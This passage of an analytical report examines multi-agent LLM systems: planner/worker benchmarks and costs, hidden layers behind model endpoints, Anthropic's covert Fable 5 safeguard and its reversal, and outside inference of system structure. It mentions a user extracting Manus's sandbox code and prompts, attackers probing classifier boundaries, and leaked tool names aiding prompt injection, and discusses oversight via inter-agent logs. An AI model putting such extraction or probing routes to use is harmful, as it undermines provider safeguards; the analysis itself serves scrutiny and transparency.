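Weak planners also cause failures. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics* describes a test by the company Writer, which ran 22 business tasks on six models under two orchestration layers. Delegation scored around 0.85 on the two strongest models and around 0.45 on the fast, cheap ones. Arize sells software for monitoring agents, so it may have an interest in reporting such failures, but the result is consistent with *SwarmBench*, where weak orchestrators caused redundant rounds of work.

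#### Small models against a larger one

The small-agents paper makes a bolder claim for division. Żywot and colleagues found that a team of Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters each could match or beat a single model with 32 billion. They also tested one 8-billion-parameter model with the same tools, which is the better control for the effect of division. In all three cases below, the main model reasons before it acts:

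| Benchmark | One 8B model (%) | Team of 8B models (%) | One 32B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The team answered two more questions correctly than the single model of the same size on each of GAIA, MuSiQue and Humanity's Last Exam, differences that could easily be chance. Its large gains were on GPQA and AIME, where it hardly ever called a worker. Without its memory store, the team scored almost exactly the same on these two benchmarks as the 8B model reasoning without tools. These gains evidently came from the store, and a developer could give a single model the same stored analysis of the question.

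The AIME results also indicate how noisy these scores are. The team made no tool calls on AIME, so removing its coding worker should not have changed the score, but it rose from 55.0% to 60.0%. The lead over the 32B model is only twice that 5-point change.

The experiment offers better evidence for saving money on workers. On GAIA, the team with a reasoning 8B orchestrator scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. When no component reasoned first, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%, so weak workers did limit the team when its plan was poor. The team was also faster, averaging 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 24.8 for the single 8B model and 34.3 for the 32B model, all with reasoning and on the same hardware.

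### An expensive planner with cheap workers

Anthropic presented its Research system in 2025 as a way to get better answers by spending more, and a year later promoted the same arrangement as a way to save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 planning for Claude Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by Claude Fast, which sells add-ons for Claude Code, gives the underlying numbers as 86.8% correct at \$18.53 per question for the mixed team and 90.8% at \$40.56 for the Fable 5 baseline.

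The accounts disagree about what the baseline was. The Decoder describes it as Fable 5's own performance, which suggests a single agent, while Arize describes it as a team made up entirely of Fable 5. If Arize is right, both systems divided the work, and the result shows only that cheaper workers did nearly as well as expensive ones. If the baseline was a single agent, the systems differed both in whether they divided the work and in which models they used, so the result can't separate the two effects. Neither account includes Sonnet 5's score without a planner.

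"96% of the performance" also makes the loss sound smaller than it may be to a user. Wrong answers rise from 9.2% to 13.2%, a 43% increase. The mixed team saves \$22.03 per question, or about \$550 for each additional wrong answer. On these figures, it is the better choice unless a wrong answer costs the user more than that.

#### Where the saving comes from

A simple formula shows what the saving depends on. Let $f$ be the planner's cost as a share of what the original system cost. The workers take over the rest. Let $p$ be their price per token relative to the original model, and $k$ the number of tokens they use relative to what the original model would have used for the same work. Then

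$$\text{cost ratio} = f + (1 - f)\,p\,k.$$

With invented inputs of $f = 0.2$, $p = 0.3$ and $k = 1.1$, the ratio is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.33 \approx 0.46$. This matches Anthropic's figure, but many other combinations would also give 0.46, so the match is not evidence about the real inputs.

Price changes alone can alter the cost ratio considerably. When Anthropic promoted the pattern in July 2026, Fable 5 cost \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5 had introductory prices of \$2 and \$10, so $p$ was 0.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at \$8 and \$40, and Sonnet 5's standard prices are \$3 and \$15, which makes $p$ 0.375. If $f$ and $k$ stayed at 0.2 and 1.1, the cost ratio would rise from about 0.38 to 0.53.

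The workers save money only if $pk$ is below 1, and a low price per token doesn't guarantee that. Arize cites a test in which the software company Databricks ran models on its engineers' real coding work. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet ended up costing slightly more per task, at \$2.09 compared with \$1.94 for Opus, and it completed 81% of the tasks compared with 87%.

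#### Why short tasks lose money

Delegation adds a cost even if the workers are efficient, because both the planner and the worker use paid tokens to write and read the assignment and the report. Claude Fast considers a 2,000-token assignment and a 2,000-token report. At the July prices, this exchange cost \$0.144. Each million tokens that Sonnet read in place of Fable saved \$8, so the savings covered the cost of the exchange once the worker had read 18,000 tokens. With Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5's standard price, the exchange costs \$0.132 and the saving falls to \$5 per million tokens, which raises the break-even point to 26,400 tokens. These figures leave out caching and any instructions that the worker needs in addition to its assignment.

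Caching can affect cost as much as the messages do. On Anthropic's platform, saving text to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. If ten new workers each save the same context, the total is 12.5 times the normal price for that context. If one worker handles all ten requests while the cache lasts, it saves the context once and reads it nine times, for a total of 2.15 times the normal price.

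Claude Fast reports that Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, tested the same two models on BrowseComp200, an easier subset whose questions each require reading about 0.37 million tokens, compared with about 31 million in the full set. Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and answered no better. This is a secondhand account of one engineer's experiments, but the result is plausible because these questions give the workers little to read, while the planner still has to write assignments and read reports.

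Adding workers can also look more efficient than it is. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the paper calls the efficient range. But total tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising. In a hypothetical case where four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the average falls by a fifth while the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000.

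#### Holding the standard of checking equal

A single agent may also be cheaper because it checks less. In *Coordinator pattern*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, Abrams (2026) tried to remove this difference by setting a task that required checking. Each system had to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States and verify all twenty facts on the parks' official pages. Fable 5 planned the work for Sonnet 5 workers in one run and did everything itself in the other.

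When the single agent could decide how much to check, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Abrams therefore instructed it to verify every fact with at least two separate page fetches. Under that rule, the two systems read about the same amount, and the team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster. Sonnet processed between 84% and 98% of the team's input tokens.

The comparison reports costs from real bills, but it covers only one question. Its result also depends on the user wanting a second source for each fact. For a user who would accept one official page per fact, the relevant comparison is with the cheaper single agent, which does better than the team.

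### A cheap model with an expensive adviser

The Decoder also reports Anthropic's result for the reverse arrangement, in which Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, with roughly one consultation per task.

Krohn gives the missing baseline in the podcast episode *Fable 5 as Advisor*. On 482 tasks, Sonnet 5 alone solved just over 75% at \$0.75 per task, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 together solved 84% at \$1.40, and Fable 5 alone solved 92% at more than \$2. Sonnet alone therefore solved about 82% as many tasks as Fable alone, at roughly a third of the cost.

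These numbers allow a comparison with a much cruder system that sends each task to one of the two models at random. If the pair's \$1.40 is 63% of Fable's cost, Fable costs about \$2.22 per task. Randomly sending 44% of tasks to Fable and the rest to Sonnet would then also cost \$1.40 per task on average and solve about 82.5% of them. The adviser beats random assignment by about 1.5 percentage points, or seven of the 482 tasks. Because the figures used here are rounded and second-hand, the real advantage could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

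An earlier pair did better on this test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet with Opus as adviser scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual and cost 11.9% less per task. No random mixture of a cheap model and a more expensive one can cost less than the cheap model. Good advice probably prevented failed attempts that would have cost more than the advice. Anthropic sells the feature, so an independent test would be useful.

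The timing of advice may matter as much as the choice of adviser. In another of Martin's experiments, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 together achieved about 90% of the improvement that Fable achieved alone, for about 34% of the token cost. Fable's initial ranking of ideas was negatively correlated with what later worked. Its advice helped during the task, when Sonnet had got stuck making marginal improvements and Fable redirected it. This is another reason to let a planner revise its plan.

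### Fugu against its own workers

Fugu raises the question of whether a combination of models can beat its own best member. Sakana AI compared both of its products with three models from their pool:

| Benchmark | Best of the three workers | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 92.9 | 93.2 |
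| LiveCodeBench Pro | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning, scientific charts | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| τ³ Banking, customer dialogue | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | 74.7 | 73.3 |
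| MRCRv2, retrieval from long texts | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best worker on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three. Two of the losses involve long texts, where dividing the material among workers might be expected to hurt. Comparing it with the best worker on each test is demanding, since a customer doesn't know in advance which worker that will be. Opus 4.8 alone didn't score higher than Fugu-Ultra on any of these tests.

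The faster Fugu is less dependable. It trails Opus by 10.2 points on SWE-bench Pro, where its score is close to GPT-5.5's 58.6, and it trails GPT-5.5 by 8.2 points on MRCRv2. A selector that always chose the right worker would have avoided both losses.

Most of the workers' scores come from their providers, who may have used different harnesses. Sakana AI ran its own products on the coding-agent tests in deliberately minimal harnesses. *Reproducing Claude's Agentic Search Benchmark Scores* (Li, 2026) reports that harness settings are a common reason why outsiders get lower scores than Anthropic publishes, and that a few settings that hardly matter in short conversations become important after 30 or more tool calls. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such effects can be. A difference of a few points between Fugu-Ultra and a worker could therefore come from the harness, whichever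 scored higher. Sakana AI doesn't give token counts or costs alongside the scores, so readers can't answer the equal-budget question from the table.

One of Sakana AI's experiments used the same harness for every system. Each system had 123 attempts to improve the training program of a small language model, with the same computing time per attempt, and Sakana AI repeated this three times. The score was the average number of bits the trained model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. Sakana AI calls the gains modest but consistent. The 0.0007 difference is smaller than the spread between repetitions (0.0019 for Fugu-Ultra and 0.0011 for the other model), so three repetitions are too few to show which is better.

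### Do written messages make a system easier to oversee?

Dividing a system into components may also make its work easier to inspect, which scores and bills don't measure. Components usually have to write to each other, so a person can read the assignments and reports they exchange. A single model in a loop leaves a log of its tool calls, but any division of the task may appear only in its private reasoning.

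Whoever holds the messages between components can use them to find failures. Anthropic could diagnose its Research system's failures only after it had recorded every step. It also monitors the agents' interactions without reading users' conversations. On its developer platform, a session's log records each new worker, assignment and report. Abrams recommends looking for runs in which no worker started, because the planner then answered from its own knowledge and the customer paid for an expensive model but got no research.

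The national parks task also shows that such a log can fail to reveal an error. Both the team and the single agent verified all twenty facts on official pages, but they took the list of the ten largest parks from the model's memory, and it wrongly included Kings Canyon, the twelfth largest, instead of Great Smoky Mountains. An assignment to look up the fee for Kings Canyon reads the same whether or not the planner has checked the list. The worker's report then cites an official source, which makes the answer look better supported than it is. A reader could have caught the mistake by questioning the list, which is easier when it is written down, but nothing in the message indicates a problem.

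Some decisions leave no explanation. Fugu picks a worker without writing any text, so a log can record its choice but no written reason. When an executor calls Anthropic's adviser tool, it sends an empty request that doesn't explain why it is asking for help. Krohn notes that the advice comes back without the adviser's private reasoning. Even when a component writes a reason, that reason may have had little influence on what it did.

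Dividing a system into components can also make its behaviour harder to predict from the instructions. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change what the subagents did. On its developer platform, a planner's only information about its workers' names, instructions and tools is what the developer writes in the planner's prompt. If that description is out of date, the planner's messages will describe workers that don't exist.

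A stronger argument for division is that it gives developers places to intervene. To find out whether a worker searched for Kings Canyon because of its assignment, a developer can change the park's name in the assignment, rerun the worker several times and compare the results. With a single model, the same decision may be spread over a long private chain of reasoning that nobody can edit as cleanly. Changing a worker's assignment requires control of the running system, which a customer who receives only the final answer doesn't have.

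## What a model's name leaves unsaid about a deployed service

A customer who sends a request to an endpoint normally gets back an answer and a model name. The name usually refers to a set of weights, but the provider runs other software between the customer and those weights, and any of it can change the answer. Sakana AI openly sells Fugu as a combination of other companies' models, but many providers tell their customers much less about what they run.

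### Eight layers between request and answer

Suppose the user sends the ferry request through a *reseller*, a company that sells access to other companies' models. The request could then pass through all the layers below, though few services have every layer and the order varies.

| Layer | What it can change | What the customer normally learns | Why the provider may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
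| Reseller or gateway | Which company and model receive the request | The model name on the price list | A cheaper model leaves a larger margin |
| Safety classifier | Whether the request goes ahead, and on which model | The restricted topics in general terms, and sometimes a notice | Exact rules would help people get round them |
| Router | Which model answers | That a router exists, but often not what it chose | Freedom to cut costs and change models |
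| Orchestrator | How many calls the system makes, and what text each receives | The final answer, and perhaps a summary of the steps | Competitors could copy the design |
| Hidden instructions | Length, tone, refusals, use of tools | Seldom the full text | Competitors could copy the wording, and attackers could exploit it |
| Model weights | Everything the model can do | A name, sometimes with a version number or date | Size and training methods are trade secrets |
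| Numerical precision | The probability of each token, usually slightly | Usually nothing | Lower precision is cheaper, and the difference may seem too small to mention |
| Output filter | Whether the answer arrives whole | A refusal, or an answer that breaks off | Exact rules would help people get round them |

The reseller holds the account with the model's developer, so any notice from the developer reaches the reseller's software first. If that software drops the notice, perhaps because nobody wrote the code to display it, the customer never learns of it. A reseller can also send customers' requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

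A *safety classifier* estimates whether a request or an answer belongs to a restricted category. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage safety check on Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's hidden states on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which is trained to judge the input and output. Even a plain call to one named model can therefore involve another model that the customer didn't choose.

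*Numerical precision* is the number of bits the provider uses for each number in the calculation. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 50 gigabytes at four bits. The smaller version needs less hardware and is usually somewhat less accurate, but a provider could sell both under the same name.

The reasons in the last column justify withholding different amounts of information. If a provider published exactly where its classifier blocks a virology question, someone could word a dangerous request to fall just short of that point. Telling a user that a different model answered reveals much less, though a patient attacker can still look for the boundary by sending many variants and noting which ones trigger the notice. Hidden instructions may list a system's tools, and an attacker who knows their names can write a more convincing prompt injection.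 Trade secrecy covers how a company trained its models or wrote its prompts, but telling a customer that three models took part reveals neither. Cost is the weakest reason, because the customer is paying for whatever the provider has reduced.

### Manus: what the code showed and what its maker said

When the Chinese start-up Monica introduced its agent Manus in March 2025, it disclosed little about the orchestrator or the weights. Its promotional video mentioned a multi-agent system based on several models, but Berlich noted in *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* that the video didn't identify them.

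A user called Jian then asked Manus for the code that ran in its sandbox, and got it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports what he found, along with a response from Yichao Ji, Monica's chief scientist. The evidence for each claim differs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Manus used a Claude Sonnet model | Jian's reading of the code, which Ji confirmed |
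| The model had 29 tools, and Manus used Browser Use, an open-source program for operating a web browser | Jian's reading of the code |
| The version was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | Ji's word |
| Manus also used modified versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models | Ji's word |
| Users communicated only with an executor, while a planner and a knowledge agent worked behind it | Ji's word, with weak support from Manus's own output |
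| The executor had no access to the details of those other agents | Ji's word |

Ji said that the sandbox code only receives commands from the agents. If so, the code can't show how many agents there are, because a single Claude model in a loop could send the same commands as a planner and an executor working together.

Berlich provides weak support for Ji's account. Asked by Berlich to describe itself, Manus listed planner, knowledge and data source modules, two of which match that account. But models often invent details about their own construction, and if the names came from the executor's instructions, Monica wrote those too. The answer is compatible with the executor's isolation, since a component's context can include another component's name without including that component's prompt or memory.

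Ji said the isolation was meant to limit the length of the context. He added that the isolation explains why users who trick Manus into revealing its prompts typically get invented ones. This is plausible, because the executor can't repeat text that never entered its context. But a company could also use this explanation to dismiss a genuine leak as invented, and an outsider with only the leaked text couldn't tell the difference.

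### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

A provider can disclose that it uses a router and still leave users unsure which model answered a particular message. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system whose router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. ChatGPT users therefore had reason to expect some switching based on a question's difficulty.

The following month, subscribers complained about another kind of switching. According to *OpenAI čelí kritice*, an article on the Czech technology site CDR.cz, users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-5 said ChatGPT sometimes moved them to a more restrictive model without notice, mostly when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. They couldn't turn this off and often couldn't tell when it had happened. One user suspected a hidden router and called the choice of models in the menu theatre.

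Nick Turley of OpenAI replied that the new routing was temporary, applied to individual messages, and mainly concerned sensitive and emotional topics. He said it was meant to protect users, especially vulnerable ones. His reply confirms that ChatGPT switched models on such topics, but it doesn't support the broader allegation that the menu has no real effect.

OpenAI has a serious reason for switching models, since a more cautious model may well be safer for a person in crisis. But that reason explains the switch better than the lack of a clear notice. When a service routes each message separately, one conversation can contain answers from several models, and a user comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 needs to know which model wrote each answer.

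### Claude Fable 5: visible fallbacks and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with them, the two models have the same weights. Vetted partners got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and the public got Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic re-runs some blocked Fable 5 requests on an Opus model, so the answer to a Fable 5 request may come from a different set of weights.

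#### What customers learn about a fallback

At launch, the visible safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at *distillation*, which means training another model on Fable 5's outputs. The fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. What a customer learns depends on how the request arrives:

| Route | What Anthropic does with a flagged request | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
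| Claude apps | Re-runs it on an Opus model | A notice, with the name of the model that answered |
| API, by default | Blocks it | A response that gives the reason and category |
| API, if the customer has switched on fallback | Re-runs it on a designated model | The answer, with a record of the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Always re-runs it | An event in the session's record |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a blocked API request returns a stop reason along with code 200, the standard web code for success. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the block as a normal reply, and its users might never learn why their answer was missing.

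The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. In the ferry case, a page about a ship that spilled toxic cargo might trigger the toxicology check, even though the user asked only about safety records. After an automatic switch to Opus, a conversation in the apps stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

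Fallbacks can be common even in technical work that isn't obviously dangerous. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 hit a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. If the flagged runs had been a random sample, and Opus had done as well on them as on the whole test, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. The 2.6-point shortfall may be partly chance. It could also mean that Opus is weaker on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or that a model does worse when it takes over half-finished work.

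Anthropic has changed both the classifiers and the fallback model without changing the name Fable 5. In June, Constellation Research quoted the help page as naming Opus 4.8 for all fallbacks, including most biology questions. The current page names Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and life sciences, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic also cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and API on 6 August, but the help page lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as due to follow. During such a gap, the same biology question can be answered by Fable 5 through one company and blocked through another.

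The fallback also shows up on the bill, because Anthropic charges Opus rates for the Opus answer. *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) notes that Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

#### The safeguard that users could not detect

For requests to help develop frontier language models, Anthropic originally chose a different method. It has since replaced the relevant passage of the system card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it at the time. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness without telling the user. The passage gave three examples of how:

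- *prompt modification*, in which software changes the text that the model receives;
- *steering vectors*, which software adds to the model's hidden states to push its output in a chosen direction;
- *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which adds or adjusts a small number of weights, as a LoRA module does.

The answer could thus come from Fable 5 with altered instructions, altered internal calculations or slightly altered weights, all under the same name. Anthropic said it expected minimal effects on the model's behaviour apart from the intended one, in a part of the passage that thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also preserved. If that was right, a user could have noticed little except a worse answer.

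Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent as many requests as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more requests than average, which would lower that share, but the safeguard could still have affected some of them often.

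News reports disagree about what Anthropic hid. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable 5 quietly rerouted certain requests to a lesser model, but according to the original system card, the rerouting was visible and the hidden safeguard involved no rerouting. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) and Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) are consistent with the card. Goldman adds that a single paragraph in a 319-page document described the safeguard. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, but users could not tell when it applied to them.

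#### The objections and Anthropic's reply

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Will Brown, research lead at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told WIRED that developers wouldn't know whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, because nothing would alert them. He also pointed to the independent firms that test models for safety and reliability. This second objection is particularly strong, because a tester whose requests resembled frontier AI development might measure the weakened version and publish the result as Fable 5's normal performance. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the policy supported the view that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

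Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It said that an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which had allowed the company to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

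The argument has some merit. A notice shows an attacker at once whether a new wording worked, and without one the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer. But hiding the block also keeps that information from innocent users whom the classifier flags by mistake. They may build on a bad answer when they could have rephrased the request, complained or tried another model. Outsiders would also have found it hard to check Anthropic's claim about false positives, since the people affected wouldn't have known they had been flagged.

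Flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back to an Opus model in the apps or return a reason on the API. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives as it refined the classifiers. It revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a changelog, but the card now describes the original safeguard only as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities. Readers can learn the safeguard's methods only from a quotation or an old copy of the card, so people who rely on a provider's disclosures would benefit from saving dated versions.

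A notice is good evidence that Anthropic switched models, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the model stayed the same, because a provider's software can misidentify the model it is serving.

### Faults that Anthropic did not know about

In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults, none of which involved a deliberate change of model.

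The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

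The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer who tested the model through Google would almost certainly have found no misrouting.

The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

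The third involved numerical precision. Anthropic's models computed next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the model's code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.40012 and 0.40008. At 32 bits the first is larger, but at 16 bits both round to the same number. When different parts of the calculation gave different results for which token was most probable, the most probable token could be dropped from consideration.

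Anthropic had worked around this problem since December 2024. In late August 2025, it introduced what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second error. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

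Anthropic attributes the faults to its infrastructure and does not mention any change to the model's weights. If that account is right, proof that the correct weights were running would not have revealed any of the faults. A statistical test for model substitution might have detected a difference, but the tester could easily have mistakenly concluded that Anthropic had swapped the model.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the reported failures harder to examine. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

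Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes its account more credible, since much of that detail is embarrassing to the company, but customers had no way to check whether it reduced quality for those reasons.

#### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar episode in 2026 involved the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse:

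| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| A bug made the harness discard old reasoning at every turn, when it should have done so once after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive work |
| A hidden instruction asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final answer | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

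The second change accidentally created conditions much like those in which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. It also made Claude Code lose the benefit of caching, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic had explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product, though most users kept the new default. It doesn't mention telling users about the other two changes when it made them. Goldman reports that developers complained Anthropic had changed Claude Code quietly, which fits those two changes better than the first.

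Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from its engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause. Many employees were also using a non-public build of Claude Code, and Anthropic promised that more of them would switch to the public one. The API was unaffected, so a developer who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through it in early April would have found nothing wrong, even if a colleague using the same model in Claude Code was getting noticeably worse results.

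## Inferring a system's structure from outside

A customer who wants to know what a service consists of, or whether it has changed, can examine only what the endpoint returns and when. Sakana AI's Fugu is a useful test case for inferring a system's structure from outside. Sakana AI says it deliberately hides which models handled a request, but it has published a technical report on the design, so readers can check outsiders' inferences against the report.

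### Six signals

Token counts are the most informative signal, because providers bill by them. If a customer sends 100 tokens, gets 300 back and pays for 20,000, the service must have processed text that the customer never received. Either several components or a single model with tools could explain this. Sakana AI's *Pricing* explains how this works for Namazu, its Japanese-language model, which can search the web several times during one request. The bill adds up the input of every internal call, including the history resent each time.

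Customers cannot identify the worker model from the faster Fugu's price per token. Until 5 January 2027, Sakana AI charges the rate of the top-tier model in the customer's pool, whichever model answers. After that date, the rate will depend only on the length of the input.

A long response time could mean that a planner and workers are taking turns, that one model is reasoning at length, or that the request waited in a queue. Sakana AI gives pay-as-you-go requests priority over those on monthly plans, so two customers can wait different times for the same work. Response time is also a poor way to count workers, because ten workers in parallel take only as long as the slowest. It is more useful for ruling out a specific claim. If a provider says that one model wrote 9,000 tokens in sequence and never exceeds 100 tokens per second, the complete answer must take at least 90 seconds. If it arrives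 in 40, part of the provider's statement is wrong.

Many services stream an answer, sending it in pieces. A pause followed by a steady flow suggests that the service finished some hidden work and then streamed the last component's text, though a single reasoning model also pauses before it writes. If the whole answer arrives at once, an orchestrator may have merged several reports, or an output filter may have held back the text until it had checked all of it.

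An error message that names another company's model is fairly good evidence that the service has some connection to that company, though that may be only a rarely used fallback. The format of an error is much weaker evidence. Sakana AI's *Models* describes endpoints that imitate both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces so that customers can keep their existing programs. An error in OpenAI's format may therefore mean only that a programmer copied it.

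Tool traces are records of searches, file reads and other tool calls. If Fugu-Ultra works inside a customer's own coding tool, its workers' calls reach the customer's program, which can log them. Suppose the log shows the system reading a file, doing other work, and then rereading the unchanged file. A second worker that started without the first worker's transcript would do this, but so would a single model whose harness had dropped the file from its context. The number of searches doesn't reveal the number of workers either, because one model may search many times.

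The last signal is the system's description of itself, which is more reliable about a component's role than about its underlying model. A component's instructions usually state its role and may name the components it works with, so it can repeat this information. The instructions often don't name the underlying model, so the component may guess from its training data, which can include conversations with other companies' models. The provider also writes the instructions, which is one reason Manus's description of itself was weak evidence.

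### Requesty's probe of Fugu-Ultra

In June 2026, Requesty, a company that sells model routing, probed Fugu-Ultra and the faster Fugu. Requesty may have had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with an account can check its main evidence, the token counts. For one query to Fugu-Ultra, they were:

| Part of the count | Tokens | Field in Sakana AI's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible input and output | 2,223 | `input_tokens` and `output_tokens` |
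| Orchestration input | 11,253 | `orchestration_input_tokens` |
| Orchestration output | 9,234 | `orchestration_output_tokens` |
| Total | 22,710 | `total_tokens` |

Adding the three numbers gives the correct total, though the format could suggest otherwise. In OpenAI's interface, which Fugu imitates, the "details" fields list tokens already included in the main count. Sakana AI reports orchestration tokens in similar fields but explains that they are additional and that customers pay the standard prices for them. Orchestration therefore accounted for about 90% of the tokens in this query. At the prices of the later version 2.0, \$5 per million input tokens and \$30 per million output tokens, the orchestration tokens would cost about \$0.33 without caching, and the visible tokens at most \$0.07.

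The counts are good evidence that Fugu-Ultra did a lot of work between the request and the answer, but they don't show how many components did it. The orchestration input of 11,253 tokens is a sum over all the internal calls. It could come from one call or from three calls of 3,751 tokens each. One model called five times in a loop would come within three tokens of this total if its input started at 1,000 tokens and grew by 625 at each call. The output count is just as ambiguous, because Fugu-Ultra's planner reasons before it writes a workflow and the count doesn't separate this reasoning from the workers' reports.

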